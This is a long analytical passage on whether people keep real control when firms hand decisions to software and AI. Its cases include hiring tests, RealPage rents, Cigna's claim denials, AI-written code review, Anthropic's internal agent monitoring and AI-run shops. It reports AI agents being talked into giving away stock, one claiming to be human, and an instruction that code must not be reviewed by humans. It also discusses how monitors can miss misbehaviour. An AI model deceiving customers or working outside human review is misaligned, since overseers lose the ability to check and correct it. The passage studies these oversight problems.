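Recruiters with AI did better than recruiters without it and worse than a good AI would have done alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) found the same pattern in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, which pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. To compare tasks as different as reading scans and classifying images, they divided the gap between average scores by how widely scores typically vary. By convention, the result, called a standardised difference, is small at 0.2, medium at 0.5 and large at 0.8.

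| Person with AI, compared with | Standardised difference |
|---|---|
| The person alone | +0.64 |
| The better of the person alone and the AI alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where people alone beat the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI alone beat people | −0.54 |
| The same, for choosing between set options | −0.27 |
| The same, for creating open-ended content | +0.19 (could be chance) |

Two of the experiments used the same design and an AI that was right 73 per cent of the time. People who had to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. People who had to identify birds in photographs were right 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with the AI, which was better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the machine.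 If so, someone who can't do the work herself usually can't supervise it either.

In more than 95 per cent of the systems studied, the person had the final say, as a hotel manager or a director would. Neither having the software explain its recommendation nor having it state its confidence made a significant difference across these experiments, though these are the usual advice for helping such a person.

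Results varied widely around the average, and most of the experiments used short tasks chosen for convenience. Comparing a team with the better of two results also slightly favours the baseline, since a firm rarely knows in advance whether its staff or its software will do better. Software has also improved a great deal since mid-2023. That probably moves some tasks from the row where people improve the result to the row where they worsen it, though it may also improve teams that write and design things together. In Wiles and colleagues' experiment, managers sign off longer documents that they believe an AI colleague wrote, a kind of task that was rare in this older work. The researchers didn't measure how well software alone would have found the errors, so their results can't be added to this table.

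### Managers who overruled a hiring test

Participants in an experiment have little to lose, but *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied managers who were filling real jobs. Fifteen firms had bought an online test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. An algorithm turned each applicant's answers into a green, yellow or red score. The firms encouraged managers to consider the scores but let them hire anyone they liked.

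The main measure of a good hire was how long the person stayed. This mattered because workers spent their first weeks in paid training, and half left within 99 days. *Testing versus Manager Discretion in Hiring*, a summary by the NBER, which circulated the study, reports that testing increased the average stay by about 15 per cent. Among workers who left, those with green scores stayed 12 days longer than those with yellow, who stayed 18 days longer than those with red.

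Hoffman and colleagues then looked at exceptions, which they defined as hiring someone with a lower score while a higher-scoring applicant was not hired. Their data from after the test was introduced cover about 400,000 applicants, 91,000 hires and 445 managers. Managers who made more exceptions ended up with workers who left sooner, even when their applicants had similar scores. If managers had made exceptions only when they knew something the test had missed, such as how an applicant came across in an interview, those who made more exceptions should have ended up with better workers. Managers might have accepted shorter stays in return for better work, but the researchers found no sign that exceptions made workers more productive among the quarter or so whose hourly output they could see.

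This is good evidence that managers as a group overruled the test too often. It doesn't show that every exception was a mistake, and a firm that banned them all would also lose the good ones. The study compared managers who chose to make many exceptions with managers who chose to make few, and nobody assigned them at random. The researchers could see who was hired but not who had turned down an offer, so a manager whose green applicants all declined looks as if she overruled the test. They tried to correct for this, but some of the error may remain.

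The closest evidence on pricing is Garcia and colleagues' estimate that an algorithm would have priced rooms at nine hotels better than the managers did. They based this estimate on a model of how customers respond, whereas the hiring study used observed outcomes for the people hired.

### Telling agreement from deference

A manager's acceptance rate doesn't show whether she agrees with the software or just approves whatever it proposes. Financial economists had the same problem when they studied shareholder votes, and one of their solutions would also work for software.

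Large investors own shares in thousands of companies and can't study every vote, so they buy advice from proxy advisers. The largest, Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS), covers almost 40,000 company meetings. A fund that follows ISS on every vote is in much the same position as Means's small shareholder with his proxy form. *Seven Questions about Proxy Advisors* (Larcker and Tayan, 2024) cites research in which opposition from ISS was associated with a 51 per cent difference in support among institutional investors, but only 2 per cent among private ones. But institutions may simply notice the same bad proposals that ISS does, as ISS itself has argued.

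Malenko and Shen (2018) described their solution in a letter to the American securities regulator, enclosing their 2016 paper. In 2010 and 2011 ISS used a fixed rule to decide which companies' executive pay to examine closely before shareholders voted on it. The rule compared each company's one-year and three-year shareholder returns with its industry median. Companies below the median got an in-depth review, and ISS was more likely to recommend a vote against their pay.

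A company whose returns put it in the 49th percentile is hardly different from one in the 51st, since a small movement in share prices could have swapped them. Because of the rule, though, ISS opposed the pay plans of about 25 per cent of companies just below the line and 10 per cent of those just above it. Any sudden drop in shareholders' support at the line must therefore come from the extra 15 per cent of companies that ISS opposed. Malenko and Shen divided the drop by that 15 per cent and found that a single negative recommendation reduced support by 25 percentage points. (Average support must have fallen by a little under 4 points at the line, since 0.15 × 25 is 3.75.)

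The method fails if something else changes at the line, so the researchers checked whether anything did. Executive pay and other features of the companies didn't jump there. Companies hadn't bunched just above the line, as they would have if they could manipulate their returns to escape a review. Support didn't jump in 2012, after ISS had dropped the rule, or in votes on directors, which the rule had never covered.

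Malenko and Shen also found that the ordinary correlation between ISS's advice and the votes was about the same size as their 25-point effect. If ISS and well-informed investors had been identifying the same bad pay plans, the correlation should have been larger than the effect of the advice. They infer that ISS's recommendations had little to do with what investors found in their own research, perhaps because ISS applied one set of rules to every company. ISS had the most influence at companies where many of the shareholders were small or short-term institutional investors, who have the least reason to do research. The estimate applies only to pay votes at companies near the cutoff in those two years, though the correlation was stable in other years.

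A later study, *Proxy Advisory Firms and Corporate Shareholder Engagement*, uses a different ISS threshold to examine company conduct. Companies quickly expanded their dealings with shareholders when their pay votes fell on the side of the threshold that triggered a review of those dealings. Researchers can therefore use a threshold to measure a recommendation's effect on conduct as well as on votes.

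Much business software also has thresholds. Suppose a bank's software recommends lending to anyone who scores 600 or more, and two loan officers make the final decisions. Nine in ten applicants score far from 600, where the right answer is usually obvious. The figures are invented:

| | Officer A | Officer B |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the software overall | 95% | 95% |
| Approves applicants who score 590 to 599 | 52% | 4% |
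| Approves applicants who score 600 to 609 | 56% | 97% |

Officer A's approval rate rises slightly as applicants get slightly better, as it should, so she is making up her own mind about the close cases. Officer B's approval rate jumps by 93 points between almost identical applicants, so he is following the recommendation. The EU Court of Justice's SCHUFA ruling depended on whether lenders "draw strongly" on a score, and the size of this jump would measure how strongly they do.

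A bank that tried this would need to check that nothing else changes at 600. If officers had to write a justification for going against the software, the jump would reflect their dislike of paperwork as well as their trust, although paperwork also shifts real authority. The comparison would also be unreliable if staff could nudge an applicant's score over the line. More importantly, the method looks only at close calls, where deferring to the software does little harm. Officer B might still notice that the software had mixed up two applicants' records. To find out, the bank would have to plant some errors, as Wiles and colleagues did.

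Software without a threshold needs a different test. The hotel chain could hide the recommended price from managers on a random one in twenty room-nights and compare the prices they set with those on the other nights. Similar prices would mean the managers were agreeing with the software, while a large gap would mean they were deferring to it. Neither method would work for the yearly plan, because the chain writes only one a year and has no similar plan just across a threshold to compare it with.

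### Which decisions people improve

In Dell'Acqua's experiment, the recruiters whose AI was 85 per cent accurate took about half an hour to judge 100 applicants, which costs around $21 in wages. A firm that kept them would make about ten more wrong decisions per 100 applicants than one that let the AI decide. A rival whose recruiters approved every AI recommendation unread would waste some wages but avoid the extra mistakes. So where overrides make results worse, competition is harder on firms whose people use their judgement than on firms whose people just approve what the AI recommends. From outside, both kinds of firm have a person in charge of every decision.

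Where overrides improve results, nobody has to protect human control, because a firm that gives it up loses money. The bird-watchers and their AI were right 90 per cent of the time, against 73 for the AI alone. The available studies divide tasks roughly as follows:

| Task | Effect of letting people overrule | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing applicants for short-lived service jobs | Worse | Records of 15 firms, Hoffman and colleagues |
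| Judging mathematics from a CV | Worse with the 85% AI, no clear change with the 75% AI | Dell’Acqua |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | Worse | One experiment in Vaccaro and colleagues |
| Setting room prices | Worse | Estimate for nine hotels, Garcia and colleagues |
| Identifying birds, when people were better than the AI | Better | One experiment in Vaccaro and colleagues |
| Writing and other creative work | Probably better | Pooled experiments, Vaccaro and colleagues |
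| Checking long drafts for errors | Unknown: people catch some, but nobody compared them with software | Wiles and colleagues |
| Yearly plans, closures, senior appointments | Unknown | None of these studies |

When people do harm by overruling the software, the task is usually one that comes up often, the relevant facts are already in a database, and somebody can soon tell whether the answer was right. People do better when they know something that the software doesn't, such as which supplier is about to go bankrupt. They can lose that advantage when the software improves or when the firm starts recording what only its managers used to know.

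A firm might escape the dilemma by dividing the work in advance, so that people make the decisions they are better at and nobody overrules the software on the rest. Only three of the 106 experiments tried this. In those three, people and AI together beat both people alone and AI alone by an average of 0.22, but with so few experiments this could easily be chance. For the hotel chain, dividing the work would mean openly leaving prices to the software and keeping the plan in people's hands.

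These studies also treat any override that lowers the measured score as a mistake. Suppose a manager makes the software's rota more expensive to keep a housekeeper whom the family has promised never to lay off. A researcher measuring labour costs would record a bad override, though the manager did what the owners wanted. The extra cost would also put the chain at a disadvantage against its competitors. The family could decide to bear that cost, but only if somebody told them which overrides were mistakes and which were made to keep a promise.

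The chain's status as a human-run firm depends mostly on the yearly plan, which is also the hardest decision to study in this way. A plan's results take years to appear, and nobody sees how the rejected version would have turned out. The family could slip a bad plan into the board papers to check whether its directors were reading. But one chain will never write enough plans for the family to learn whether the directors' changes improved them.

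## Records from firms that already hand decisions to software

A family that owns hotels can find out who runs them without an experiment, because its pricing system already stores every price it recommended and every price a manager set. Other firms keep similar logs for rents, insurance claims and computer code. Anyone with such a log can calculate an *acceptance rate*, the share of the software's recommendations that people let stand. This rate is a poor measure of control, though people often use it as one.

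### Two managers who accept 94 per cent

Suppose the software makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong. A careful manager rejects 40 of the wrong ones and, by mistake, 19 good ones, so she accepts 941, or 94 per cent. Her colleague rejects 60 at random without reading any, so he also accepts 94 per cent. But only about 3 of the recommendations he rejects are wrong, so he lets about 47 mistakes through, compared with her 10.

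Now suppose the supplier improves the software until only 10 recommendations in 1,000 are wrong, and the careful manager works exactly as before:

| | Careful manager | Manager who rejects at random | Careful manager, better software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 50 | 50 | 10 |
| Wrong ones rejected | 40 | 3 | 8 |
| Good ones rejected | 19 | 57 | 20 |
| Acceptance rate | 94.1% | 94.0% | 97.2% |
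| Mistakes let through | 10 | 47 | 2 |

Her acceptance rate rises by three points although she is no less careful, so a rising rate doesn't prove that people have stopped paying attention. In the letters of the break-even rule for checking, the acceptance rate is

1 − *p*·*c* − (1 − *p*)·*f*

with *p* again the error rate, *c* the share of errors caught and *f* the share of good recommendations rejected. The log supplies one number and the formula has three unknowns. Her judgement shows in the gap between *c* and *f*. She rejects 80 per cent of the bad recommendations and 2 per cent of the good ones, while her colleague rejects 6 per cent of each. To measure that gap, a firm has to find out which recommendations were wrong, by waiting for the results or by planting errors as Wiles and colleagues did.

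### Rents that stand unless a manager objects

RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to the managers of large apartment buildings. *Rent Going Up? One Company's Algorithm Could Be Why* (2022), a ProPublica investigation by Heather Vogell and colleagues, cited former RealPage employees who said that landlords adopted as many as 90 per cent of its recommendations. RealPage has said that landlords are free to reject any recommendation, and that they accept fewer than half of those for new leases.

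Both figures could be accurate if they count different things. If the software recommends $2,000 and the manager charges $1,990, that is a rejection under a strict count and an acceptance under a looser one. Neither count considers what she would have charged on her own. If that was $1,850, the software raised the rent by $140 either way. The landlord could measure the software's effect on rents by hiding the recommendation for a few randomly chosen flats, the same test that would work for hotel rooms.

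In August 2024 the US Justice Department and eight states sued RealPage under competition law. They alleged that competing landlords gave the company confidential data about their leases, and that its software used the data to recommend rents to all of them. They also alleged that accepting a recommendation was easier than rejecting it. A landlord could switch on "auto-accept", after which recommendations within set limits took effect automatically. A manager who wanted a different rent had to give a business reason, and a RealPage adviser who disagreed could take the matter to the manager's superior. RealPage denied breaking the law.

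Auto-accept is a real example of the hotel chain's second stage. Each of these features raises the acceptance rate without changing anybody's opinion of the rents. But a landlord's head office might want such hurdles, for instance to stop on-site managers from filling flats too cheaply. Hoffman and colleagues found that firms had reason to limit exceptions to a hiring test, and the same might be true of rents. In that case a high acceptance rate partly reflects head office's authority over its staff, and whoever chose the limits there may be studying the results every month. The government's lawyers had little reason to ask whether anyone was studying them, since landlords can't lawfully coordinate their rents however closely they monitor the results.

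The Justice Department announced a proposed settlement with RealPage in November 2025, subject to a judge's approval. RealPage admitted no wrongdoing but agreed to stop using competitors' confidential data when its software generates a rent, and to train its models on confidential data only if it is at least a year old. It would also redesign features that limited rent cuts or aligned the prices of competing landlords, and accept a court-appointed monitor. By then Greystar, the largest American landlord, had reached its own agreement with the department, and more than two dozen companies had agreed to pay renters over $140 million in total to end a class action.

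These terms restrict what the software can learn from a landlord's competitors. They don't require a manager to judge a rent before she approves it, so a landlord could accept every recommendation unread and still comply.

### 1.2 seconds per claim

Firms also record how long decisions take, which can settle a question that the acceptance rate leaves open. American health insurers can refuse to pay for treatment that isn't medically necessary, and many states expect a doctor to make that judgement. In *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), Patrick Rucker, Maya Miller and David Armstrong described how the insurer Cigna handled this for certain tests. A system called PxDx compared the test a patient had received with the diagnosis on the claim. If Cigna's list didn't pair the two, the claim went into a batch for refusal, which one of the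 company's doctors signed off.

The reporters calculated from internal documents that over two months in 2022 Cigna's doctors had refused more than 300,000 claims in this way, at an average of 1.2 seconds each, or about 100 hours in total. A former Cigna doctor told them, "We literally click and submit." If it takes two minutes to read a patient's file, the doctors could have read at most one in a hundred, even if they spent no time on the rest. So they were rubber-stamping nearly all of these refusals. A longer average would have proved much less, since a file can stay open on a screen while nobody is reading it.

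Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx used simple sorting technology, not AI, that it sped up payment for common and fairly cheap tests, and that it couldn't deny anyone care because the review took place after the treatment. Denials still left patients with the bill. But Cigna's defence is partly convincing, because if a test is never justified for a given diagnosis, a doctor who reads the whole file adds nothing.

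People at Cigna decided which tests went with which diagnoses. The doctors had formal authority over each claim, but whoever kept the list of pairings had real authority. Cigna is therefore one of the clearest cases of rubber-stamping on public record. But control moved from some employees to others, and the computer applied their rule, so the case doesn't show software taking over a firm.

It is harder to say whether the people who kept the list controlled the results, because control by design depends on finding out when the design goes wrong. According to the reporters, Cigna expected only about 5 per cent of patients to appeal, so most wrongful refusals would never have reached anyone who could correct the list. The patient also bore the loss from a wrongful refusal while the company kept the money, and under the break-even rule a firm in that position has almost no financial reason to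 check.

Patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California in July 2023. In March 2025 the judge dismissed some of their claims and let others go ahead, including the claim that their insurance plans promised a decision by a medical director. The judge did not decide whether Cigna was liable.

### A company that doubled its output

Software companies are a good place to study how approval changes because programmers review each other's work. A programmer who wants to edit the company's code submits a *pull request*, a proposed change that a colleague normally reads before it goes into the product. The system records who reviewed each request and whether they commented.

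He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, obtained such records from a mid-sized company that sells software to other businesses. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told the engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, and chose completed pull requests per engineer as the measure. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company shared the data under an anonymity agreement and took no part in the analysis.

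It reached the target in the tenth month. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. Over the study, the share that the company labelled as written by AI rose from almost nothing to about 90 per cent. To estimate AI's contribution to the increase, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use the tools with the change among co-workers whose use stayed the same in those months. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by about 46 per cent at April 2026 levels of use. The rest of the doubling came from changes that affected everybody. The exact size of AI's effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them.

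The total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, and the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times. The share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. Scaling these percentages to the growth in volume gives a rough picture of what happened to every 100 changes the company used to make:

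| | Early 2025 | End of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Changes submitted | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed the change and commented | 39 | about 65 |
| A person approved it without comment | 50 | about 145 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | about 100 |

People commented on more changes in total than before. But about nine times as many changes had no human reviewer, and silent approvals nearly tripled.

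A silent approval is as ambiguous as an acceptance rate, because a reviewer who reads everything and finds no fault also leaves no comment. Half of all changes received silent approval even before AI wrote many of them, which gives some support to the view that people always rubber-stamped. Since then, the typical reviewer has kept commenting on about three changes a month while her silent approvals have roughly doubled. It looks as if she has run out of time to read closely, though the AI reviewers may have already raised the obvious problems, leaving her less to add.

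The company may have been right to review less. The share of changes that developers later undid didn't rise, and programmers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a repair than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, though these measures miss defects, outages and code that will be hard to maintain in three years. They also found that AI-written changes took about 20 per cent longer to get from the first human review to completion, after allowing for their size.

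The company cut its reviews without any competitor directly forcing it to. Its own target counted only completed changes, so a manager could get closer to it by letting more changes through without anyone reading them. Late in the study, the company also began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval, so software had taken over ratification for those changes as well. He and colleagues recommend that firms set targets for depth of review as well as output, and decide in advance which changes need no human reviewer.

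At least one firm has ruled out human review for all its code. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a study of programmers at a large multinational company, quotes the instructions that the software firm StrongDM gives its AI agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." Other programmers insist that people must "own the merge button", meaning the final approval. StrongDM's rule at least makes it clear that people don't review the code. At the company that He and colleagues studied, an engineer who did nothing but press the merge button could truthfully report that people still approved her team's code.

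### Who decides in a coding session

Reviews come after people or software have made most of the choices. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) looks at those earlier choices in Claude Code, the company's programming tool. A user types a request, and one of Anthropic's Claude AI models reads files, writes code and runs it before reporting back. The study covers about 400,000 sessions by some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026.

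Anthropic had an AI model, rather than a person, read each session transcript, list the meaningful decisions and credit each one to the user or to Claude. The model sorted the decisions into planning, such as what to do, which approach to take and what counts as finished, and execution, such as which files to change and what code to write. On average, people made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions and 20 per cent of the execution decisions.

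By the criteria for control, these users kept much of the control over aims and options and gave up most of the rest. How much they kept depends on which decisions fell into the other 30 per cent. Suppose a shopkeeper asks for a program that lists customers who are late in paying. She decides what the list is for, which accounts it covers and how it should look, and Claude decides that "late" means more than thirty days. She has made three of the four planning decisions, and a count gives all four the same weight, even though Claude's decision determines who gets a demand for money.

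Claude did more on its own when experts were in charge. A typical request from a novice led to about five actions by Claude and 600 words of output, while one from an expert led to about twelve actions and 3,200 words. Experts and people with middling knowledge also succeeded more often than novices. Their sessions ended in verified success, such as code that passed its tests, 28 to 33 per cent of the time, against 15 per cent for novices. When a session ran into trouble, 19 per cent of novices gave up without producing any code, compared with 5 to 7 per cent of everyone else. An expert can hand over a long task because she has said exactly what she wants and can tell whether she got it, so the amount of work that software does between two instructions is a poor guide to how much control a person has lost.

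Some of this pattern may come from the method. AI models rated both the user's expertise and the session's success from the same transcript, and a person who gives precise instructions and confirms the result will tend to score well on both. Anthropic suspects that managers' high success rate may partly reflect a habit of saying when they are satisfied. Anthropic also can't observe whether anyone used the code afterwards.

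The more serious limit is that the study includes only sessions in which a person was typing. Anthropic says that non-interactive use, where programs call Claude without a person in the conversation, makes up a substantial share of activity. People probably make a smaller share of the decisions there, so 70 per cent is likely too high for all use. The sessions also come from individuals in many occupations, so they can't be combined to describe any one firm.

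### Anthropic's automation index

For a single firm, the most detailed figures available come from Anthropic's measurements of itself. They use a scale from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). Epoch AI is a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, and O\*NET is a database that breaks American jobs down into tasks. Epoch's researchers wanted something similar for the work of developing AI, so they listed more than sixty tasks, such as monitoring a training run, and rated how far current systems had automated each one:

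| Rating | What the AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0, not used | Nothing useful | Everything |
| 1, marginal | Looks things up, suggests ideas, polishes text | Work much as before |
| 2, assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Do most of the steering and review everything |
| 3, collaborates | Does large parts under close direction | Make the decisions and put the parts together |
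| 4, leads | Completes most of the task from a general request | Supervise, correct its course and approve the results |
| 5, autonomous | Completes the whole task | Little or nothing |

Epoch calls its own ratings "quite subjective". Anthropic labels the levels AL0 to AL5 and applies them to its internal work records, including Slack messages. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, so roughly two thirds was at AL3, where people still make the decisions. None of the measured work had reached AL5.

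The wording of AL4 covers both judgement and rubber-stamping, since a hotel's pricing is at AL4 whether the manager studies every price or approves them all unread. Software could gain real authority over a task without the rating changing, and the task would move to AL5 only when people stopped signing off. The absence of AL5 work at Anthropic is therefore less reassuring than it sounds. But an AL4 rating does not show that people have lost control either, since researchers who choose the questions and test the answers may have as much control as they ever did.

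Claude also made most of the ratings. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI work and the lack of a standard method. The error could go either way. A model may give too much credit to an agent that writes long, confident reports, and it will miss a decision that two researchers made in conversation and never typed into Slack. Since the same errors could have affected the February figure, the rise from under 1 per cent is probably more trustworthy than the 26 per cent itself, provided that people's habits of writing things down didn't change much in between.

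### One decision in 47,000

Anthropic published figures on supervision alongside the index. In August, about 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checks every action before it takes effect, usually within seconds. That month it examined more than a billion decisions and blocked more than 21,000, or about one in 47,000. Another automated system checks the agents' transcripts afterwards and flags about 100,000 a week for further automated review. About 50 of the most serious cases a week reach a person.

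Business Today adds that the system flags one or two transcripts in every thousand. If so, it reviews between 50 and 100 million a week, and the 50 cases that monitoring sends to people are at most about one in a million. People see far more of the agents' work in the ordinary course of their own, for instance when a researcher reads the results of an experiment she asked for.

The monitor's acceptance rate is 99.998 per cent, which is hard to interpret for the same reason as the manager's 94 per cent. The agents may almost never misbehave, or the monitor may miss most of their misbehaviour. Anthropic could find out which by planting some misbehaviour and checking how much the monitor catches. The monitor looks for dangerous conduct, so it would normally pass an agent that wasted a week on a pointless experiment.

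People can properly study ten cases per working day, unlike the thousands of refusals that Cigna's doctors signed in a sitting. But a harmful decision that looks ordinary never reaches a person, just as hotel software asks for approval only outside a set range. Whether people control such a system depends largely on how they set the monitor's rules and how often they check what it lets through. The published counts don't cover either.

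The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that as Claude wrote more code at Anthropic, human review became the slowest step. A study by He and colleagues found the same bottleneck at a company that only buys AI tools.

### What firms let outsiders see

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public tests of AI models can't show how much AI is speeding up its own development, and that the evidence must come from inside AI companies. That is reasonable, but it leaves everyone else dependent on what those companies release and how well they measured it.

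METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 and concluded that a survey of how staff used the company's models provided little evidence about the overall risk (METR, 2026). It criticised the survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing. Its researchers then spent August to October 2026 studying Anthropic's data, with access to unreleased results and interviews with staff. *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*, an article about the resulting report in the Argentine newspaper Diario Popular, says that Anthropic's models were improving at nearly twice their earlier pace, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. In informal Slack polls, some employees had guessed that the latest model made them up to 12 times faster. Individual speed is not the same as company progress, but a gap this wide is a reason to distrust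 any record based on what staff feel they have delegated.

METR also found that Anthropic's researchers used the models mainly as assistants, and that development did not yet depend on fully autonomous contributions. This finding is compatible with an index in which Claude leads a quarter of the work, but it is more useful for judging who runs the firm because it covers the most important work as well as the most frequent. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised METR's view as saying that AI alone can't yet make the most important contributions to training a model.

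Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential material from the report. "We redacted a lot", McCandlish wrote in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could have helped other developers go faster. According to Diario Popular, the company removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, and METR warned readers that they would have to trust its judgement more than usual. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the missing parts include the analysis of possible bottlenecks. That analysis might have explained how the company could speed up while its human reviewers struggled to keep pace, including whether they had begun to review less. McCandlish promised that Anthropic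 would publish its own analysis within weeks.

The companies in these records came to public notice for reasons that make them unusual. Reporters and government lawyers investigated RealPage and Cigna because they suspected harm, so a landlord whose managers regularly challenged the software's recommendations would not have appeared in their accounts. The company that He and colleagues studied had embraced AI, set no limit on AI spending and was willing to give academics access. Anthropic publishes its figures to inform the public about the pace of AI, and it was preparing to sell shares on the stock market when METR published its report. Investors may like hearing that Claude leads a quarter of the research, while regulators may be reassured that a person still supervises all of it.

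AI developers also don't represent other businesses well. Their staff include the people who built the software, who are better placed than anyone to notice when it goes wrong. Much of their work is code, which a computer can test within minutes. They can afford to run a monitor over a billion decisions a month. A hotel group that buys a pricing system has no such monitor and may employ nobody who understands the forecasts. It might delegate far less of its work than Anthropic does and still have less control over the part it delegates. If the group is wholly family-owned, it has no reason to publish its logs, and outsiders are unlikely to see them unless somebody sues.

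## Trials of shops and companies run by an AI

All the firms in those records began with people making the decisions and later handed some of those decisions to AI. The organisers of a few recent trials instead put an AI in charge from the first day and bring in people only for what it can't do, such as pouring coffee or signing a lease.

### A shop in an office lunchroom

In June 2025 Anthropic announced that its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, under the name Claudius, had been running a small shop in the lunchroom of its San Francisco office. Anthropic set up the trial, Project Vend, with Andon Labs, a start-up that tests how AI agents behave in real businesses. According to the part of its instructions that the programmer Simon Willison quotes in a blog post (Willison, in *Project Vend*), Claudius owned a vending machine, was supposed to make a profit by selling popular products bought from wholesalers,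 and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It could search the web, keep notes, set prices and talk to customers over Slack, the office messaging service.

Claudius was good at finding suppliers for odd requests but ran the shop badly. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the shop lost money, employees goaded Claudius into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss, and Claudius once claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. Assessing this first phase, Anthropic wrote that it "would not hire Claudius" if it were expanding into office vending.

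Andon Labs also put a machine in the newsroom of the *Wall Street Journal*. Il Sole 24 Ore reports that journalists talked the software into giving away snacks and a PlayStation 5. A persuasive customer can sway any shopkeeper, but few shopkeepers would give away their stock. In both shops, some of the real authority passed to the customers, who had the most to gain from low prices.

The second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, went better. The Decoder reports that newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, made the business profitable and that it had expanded to New York and London, though people could still manipulate it and it still made legal errors. Anthropic had also given Claudius customer records, better information about its stock and a second AI agent called Seymour Cash as its chief executive, according to AllMind's *Project Vend*, a summary of the company's post.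 Because Anthropic changed the models, tools and organisation together, nobody can tell which change produced the profit. The shop was also in its owner's lunchroom, where it presumably paid no rent and customers walked past it every day.

### Andon Market, San Francisco

For its next trial, Andon Labs rented a shop on Union Street, in San Francisco's upscale Cow Hollow district, on a three-year lease at $7,500 a month. It gave an agent called Luna, which ran at first on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a company credit card, $100,000 and the goal of making a profit. Blooloop's *Andon Market* quotes the company's launch post as saying that Luna could otherwise "do whatever it wanted with it".

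News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) reports that Luna used this freedom to choose the goods, advertise jobs on Indeed and interview about 20 people by video call with its camera off. It turned down computer science and physics students because they had no retail experience. It also signed the shop up for rubbish collection and arranged a security system. The shop opened on 1 April 2026 with books, games, candles and art prints. Fortune (2026) reported that Luna had hired two full-time workers, but an employee told Pirate Wires that he worked part-time and was one of three.

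Within two weeks, the shop was having trouble with staff rotas and needlessly large orders. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reported at the time that Luna forecast that the shop would make a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. After five months, according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026), the shop had taken in about $20,000 and had a little over $60,000 of its budget left. Andon Labs also owed Anthropic about $20,000 for the use of its models. Luna was charging $48 for a history of the atomic bomb that normally sells for $25.

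These figures can't be the full accounts. Five months' rent comes to $37,500, and the AI bill brings the total to $57,500. If the takings went back into the budget, the shop had spent about $60,000 in all, which leaves $2,500 for five months of wages and stock. Andon Labs must have paid some of the bills from other funds. Sales of $4,000 a month wouldn't have covered even the rent.

In August the shop made headlines for dismissing a worker who had arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Barmann (2026) reported the dismissal as the AI's decision in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, while calling the shop a marketing tool for the company behind it. Luna had written an attendance policy after the shop opened but lost track of it, and months passed without any action. Andon's staff then prompted Luna to search its memory for existing policies and assess whether the worker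 was still a good fit. Luna recommended "parting ways", and Andon's staff reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

People raised the question, software proposed the answer, and people approved it and carried it out. Andon's co-founder Lukas Petersson said that the company would have stepped in if the decision had been illegal or unethical, and that a clearly stated policy warranted this one. This was a real but narrow check, much like the one the Jersey directors made in *Development Securities*.

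### Andon Café, Stockholm

Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm in mid-April 2026 and put Mona, an AI agent running on Google's Gemini, in charge. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) summarises the Associated Press's report on the café's first weeks. Mona had a budget of about $21,000 and orders to run the café at a profit, be friendly and work out the details itself. It arranged electricity and internet, advertised for staff on LinkedIn, got permits for outdoor seating and opened accounts with bread and pastry wholesalers.

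Mona ordered supplies badly. It bought 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins and four first-aid kits for a café with a handful of staff. On some days it ordered too much bread, and on others it ordered too late, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon's account of how Mona ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove. When the baristas objected, it suggested using the high-speed oven, and they pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. Because fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, it bought 22.5 kilograms of tinned ones for the fresh sandwiches. The baristas put its strangest purchases on a shelf where customers could see them and called the shelf the "Hall of Shame".

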